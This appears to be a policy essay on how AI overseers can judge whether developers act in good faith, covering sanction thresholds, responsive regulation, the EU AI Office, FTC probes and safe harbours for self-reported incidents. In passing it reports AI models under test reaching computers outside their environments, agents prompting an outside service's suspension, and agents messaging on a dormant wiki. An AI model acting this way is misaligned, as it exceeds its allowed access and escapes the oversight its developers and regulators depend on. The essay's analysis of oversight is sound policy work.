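More recent critics have spoken openly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported his resignation and also that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. That a senior employee could say this while still in his job is modest evidence in Anthropic's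 favour.

By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson led the writing of the company's safety reports, which overseers rely on, so he knows how OpenAI produced them. Coxon warned about the whole industry, but Robinson could probably say which results OpenAI had argued about and what it left out. An overseer should ask him, and ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that he is free to answer.

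Counting resignations is a poor way to compare developers. Larger companies have more of them, and companies that silence their former staff appear to have fewer critics. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also urged safety-minded employees to leave frontier companies altogether, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many follow this advice, a resignation will reveal less about the company, and fewer employees willing to report problems to overseers will remain there.

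## What an overseer should do with the judgment

After reviewing a developer's conduct, an overseer can usually estimate how likely it is that the developer is acting in bad faith, but can rarely prove it. How much evidence the overseer needs depends on what it plans to do. Asking for more records requires much less evidence than imposing a fine.

### How sure an overseer has to be

An overseer can err by acting against a sincere developer (a false alarm) or by leaving a strategic one alone (a miss). Let p be the probability of bad faith, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss.

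1. If the overseer acts, it is wrong only when the developer is sincere, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
2. If it does nothing, it is wrong only when the developer is strategic, so its expected cost is p × M.
3. Acting is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.
4. Rearranging gives the rule: act when p > F / (F + M).

A needless request for records wastes a few days of a sincere company's time, while failing to request them from a strategic company may leave a dangerous test result hidden. If we weight these harms 1 and 4, the overseer should request records when the probability that the company is strategic is above 1/(1+4), or 0.2.

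A mistaken sanction does much more harm than holding off by mistake, as long as the overseer can keep investigating and impose the sanction later. It hurts an honest company, gives every other developer a reason to share less, and may be overturned on appeal. If it does nine times as much harm as holding off by mistake, the overseer should impose a sanction only when the probability of bad faith is above 0.9. Holding off does more harm when the overseer is about to lose its chance to bring a case. If the two mistakes would then be equally harmful, the threshold falls to 0.5.

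In the earlier example of missed deadlines, one overseer started with a 0.70 probability that the developer was sincere and a 0.30 probability that it was acting in bad faith. That was already enough to ask for records, because a routine request doesn't require an accusation. After three unrelated misses, its estimate of bad faith was 0.66, still far too low for a sanction.

The overseer that started out suspicious reached an estimate of 0.92 after the same three misses, so it would have imposed a fine. Developers shouldn't be fined because a suspicious official happened to handle their case. One remedy is to start from the same estimate for every developer when deciding on a sanction, and to change it only in response to the developer's conduct. If the starting estimate is 0.30, reaching 0.9 would require conduct 21 times as likely from a strategic developer as from a sincere one. On the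 figures used earlier, a strategic developer is eight times as likely as a sincere one to fail to report an incident that the law clearly covers. One such failure raises the estimate to about 0.77, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.96.

### Restricting a model without punishing its developer

An overseer should base a fine on what the developer did and why, but should decide whether to restrict a model based on how dangerous the model is. The developer's motives matter to that decision only because they affect how much the overseer can trust the evidence.

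Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and then reads a reassuring report from its developer. A developer with a safe model would always write such a report. If the model were dangerous, a sincere developer would write one by mistake 10% of the time, and a strategic developer would write one 90% of the time.

| Probability of bad faith | Chance that the model is dangerous, after the report |
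|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% |

If leaving a dangerous model on sale is 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the threshold for a restriction is 5%. An 80% probability of bad faith is therefore enough for the overseer to restrict the model, although it is too low for the fine. The restriction is fairer because a developer with a safe model can get it lifted by letting an evaluator test the model.

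### Starting gently and escalating

Overseers deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so each response affects how the developers behave next time. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should begin by cooperating, punish a company that takes advantage of this, and cooperate again once the company has put things right. They arranged the regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, near which most cases should end, then warnings and penalties, and loss of the company's licence at the top.

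They argue that starting with punishment makes well-meaning companies defensive, while endless persuasion encourages the others to cheat. A regulator that starts gently and responds to what the company does can handle both without first working out which kind it is dealing with. Persuasion also works better when the company knows that the regulator could take much harsher measures.

An evaluator that hasn't received some transcripts might ask for them informally, then set a written deadline, then say publicly that they never arrived. An evaluator that relies on an access agreement can do little more after that, whereas the European Commission could then make a formal request and impose a fine. So it would help if access agreements let evaluators refer unresolved concerns to a regulator.

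Restoring trust, the third part of the strategy, matters because a developer that faces the heaviest inspections however it behaves has no reason to improve. But apologies are easy to make, so before restoring trust an overseer should wait for a repair it can check, such as a logging system that works when the overseer's own staff try it.

The usual criticism is that this strategy works better against small, repeated breaches than against rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose light oversight saves a developer $20 million a quarter, and a developer caught hiding a result faces two years of full inspections. Getting caught then costs $160 million. If the chance of detection is one half, hiding a result is profitable only when the developer gains more than $80 million from it. That would deter a developer from skipping a routine report, but not from hiding a result that threatens a $2 billion launch.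 And if the hidden result concerns a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, the overseer may not get a chance to respond.

Ayres and Braithwaite's defenders can reply that starting with persuasion is the default, and that a regulator may go straight to the top of the pyramid when the danger is great enough. Severe failures also often follow smaller, visible ones, such as unreviewed logs or late reports, and an overseer can escalate in response to those.

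This reply is only partly convincing, because a strategic developer has a strong incentive to behave well in small matters and deceive the overseer only about its most important launch. An overseer can allow for this by limiting the rewards for good conduct. It could give a developer with a record of prompt, accurate reports fewer forms and longer deadlines, but it should still require outside testing of new models for the most severe risks.

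### Good faith under the EU's Code

The EU has tried something close to this. During the first year of the AI Act's duties, from August 2025, it gave the benefit of the doubt to companies that had signed the Code of Practice but had not yet carried out all of it. The European Commission promised that the AI Office would not treat them as having broken their commitments and would "consider them to act in good faith". The Commission's *General FAQ* words the promise a little more weakly, saying the Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken. The Commission explained there that it had published the Code only in July 2025 and that some measures, such as stronger cybersecurity, take time.

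The Office assumed this good faith rather than inferring it from conduct. Signing was weak evidence of motive, since most leading developers signed and any of them may withdraw at any time. The assumption was a reasonable way to get companies started, but a signatory that never meant to carry out the harder commitments would have received the same year of patience.

Signatories also get "increased trust", and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, may face more questions because the Commission knows less about how they comply. That is a sound reason to ask more, whether or not Meta refused to sign in bad faith.

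By the same reasoning, a company that signs should face fewer questions about which measures it has adopted, because it has already answered some of them, but the Office should still check whether it carries those measures out. If a signatory promises to elicit a model's full capabilities, for example, the Office knows what to look for but still has to verify that the company does it.

The period of patience ended on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the Office, had found its earlier supervision "very cooperative". Developers of the riskiest models got additional questions about their duties to assess and limit severe risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs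 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies.

In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, a company's misconduct triggers escalation. The Office instead moved up a step for everyone, three weeks after the law began to allow it. That is defensible for a measure with such a low threshold, and since dozens of companies got a request, no company could read it as an accusation.

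The Commission's tone hardened after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. Christoph describes an option the Office has between a request and a recall. If a developer under scrutiny offers to reduce a severe risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A binding commitment would be more reliable for an overseer than the voluntary promises developers made to the White House.

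Threats at the top of the pyramid work only if companies believe them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. A developer might reasonably doubt that 36 people could examine several frontier models at once, so the Office may have to complete one thorough evaluation before its warnings have much effect.

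### Safety claims as consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer law to investigate AI developers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

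*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each FTC subpoena was 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

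The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, which is the hardest part of the inquiry. This standard resembles the objective sense of good faith. If a developer advertised constant monitoring of its AI agents while a third of them ran unmonitored, the claim would be deceptive even if the marketing department believed it.

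The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order forbidding the conduct, then seeks penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order. Enforcement here also starts lightly and escalates, although seven years is a long time in AI development.

A worse drawback for overseers is that enforcing consumer law can discourage disclosure. The more a company publishes about safety, the more statements the FTC can check against its internal documents. If the agency brings cases mainly against the developers that disclose most, others will learn to make fewer claims. It could reduce this effect by focusing on claims that made a product look safer than it was, rather than on a company's honest admissions of failure.

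The agency also has to avoid prejudging companies' motives. Walker reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That may be true of some companies. But if an investigator treats a company's warnings as a ploy and its reassurances as deception, nothing the company says can show good faith. Analysts of Iraq's weapons reasoned similarly when they took both the success and the failure of a search as proof of guilt.

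Equal treatment is another concern. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, which is too little information to tell whether the agency has singled Anthropic out.

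### Rules that don't depend on motive

Because motives are hard to establish, an overseer might do better to avoid judging them. It could require reports after events that anyone can recognise, check records at random, insist on access, and protect employees who speak up.

Rules that require developers to report any "serious" incident let the developers decide what is serious. A trigger based on an observable event would leave them much less discretion. Some possible triggers follow, with the cases from 2025 and 2026 that they would probably have covered.

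| Event that triggers a report | Case |
|---|---|
| A model under test reaches a computer outside the test environment | The Claude intrusions and the Hugging Face breach |
| A safeguard against severe misuse is off for more than a day | Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats |
| An outside service suspends operations because of the developer's agents | RubyGems, if the researchers who blamed OpenAI are right |
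| A leading model goes on sale without a published safety document | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |

Somebody still has to notice the event, so triggers of this kind need a duty to search the logs as well.

Random checks are good at catching common problems but bad at catching rare ones. If a developer has misdescribed 10% of its test runs, an overseer that reads five at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one, and reading 20 raises the chance to 88%. But Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one. Random checks can therefore show whether a developer describes its tests honestly, but an overseer looking for intrusions like these needs the developer to search every run.

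When access is compulsory, the overseer no longer depends on the developer's invitation. It learns less about motive, because sincere and strategic developers must both grant access, but it also has less need to know. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026).

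Employees can report things that both triggers and samples would miss, such as a manager's decision to stop testing before the score got any worse. The AI Office has a whistleblower channel for this purpose, but such a channel is of limited use to someone who expects reporting to end their career, so protection against retaliation probably matters more than the channel itself.

Someone still has to use discretion to decide, for example, whether a computer that the developer rents counts as outside the test environment. Precise triggers also encourage the creative compliance that McBarnet found in British accounting. A developer could avoid the first trigger in the table by calling an exercise "internal use" instead of a test. A regulator would need a broader clause to catch that, and applying it would take judgment.

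Martino Lena points to choices that access alone doesn't reveal. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers state these choices but leave the choices to them. An overseer could then see, for example, that one company stops after a single reassuring result while another waits for three, but would still have to judge whether stopping after one was reasonable.

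Motive also matters when a regulator sets a penalty, because most people think a deliberate deception deserves a bigger fine than an honest mistake. Objective rules still help by letting the overseer get the evidence first and postpone the question of motive until it chooses a sanction, when it should know far more.

### Protecting developers that report their own failures

A developer that finds an embarrassing incident in its old records can report it or keep quiet. A developer that cares only about money will report the incident only if:

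cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught

An overseer can raise the expected penalty for hiding a problem by searching harder or imposing larger fines. It can also lower the penalty for reporting one by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to punish those who report in time. Prosecutors and cartel authorities already offer something similar.

Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences,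 so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, it involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. The reporting scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

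Airlines have a separate scheme that is closer to what AI developers would need. An airline that promptly discloses its own violation and fixes it can usually avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying those aircraft for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. After inspectors complained to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The case suggests that a company should lose its protection from fines if it reports a danger and leaves it in place, and that someone other than the official who usually supervises the company should check the repair.

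A safe harbour for AI developers could waive fines for an incident that the developer found and reported promptly, unless the developer acted deliberately or had already concealed the incident. The overseer should still be able to restrict a dangerous model, and the developer should have to tell any victims. Otherwise a company could avoid fines by reporting confidentially while the people it harmed remained unaware.

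Reports would be much harder to keep anonymous than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but a report about agents exchanging messages on a dormant German wiki would identify one company. Regulators also can't promise to protect a developer from action by others. According to Walker, a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. That lawsuit probably did little to discourage disclosure, because OpenAI could hardly have hidden the breach. A lawsuit over an incident that nobody else could have found would discourage disclosure much more.

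The lesson can apply to safety decisions as well as incidents. On 28 September OpenAI announced it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests. A regulator may fairly ask what the tests found and whether OpenAI's earlier models have the same fault. But if it punishes the company for the bad results themselves, the next developer with a failing model will have a reason to cancel it without explanation, or to run fewer tests.
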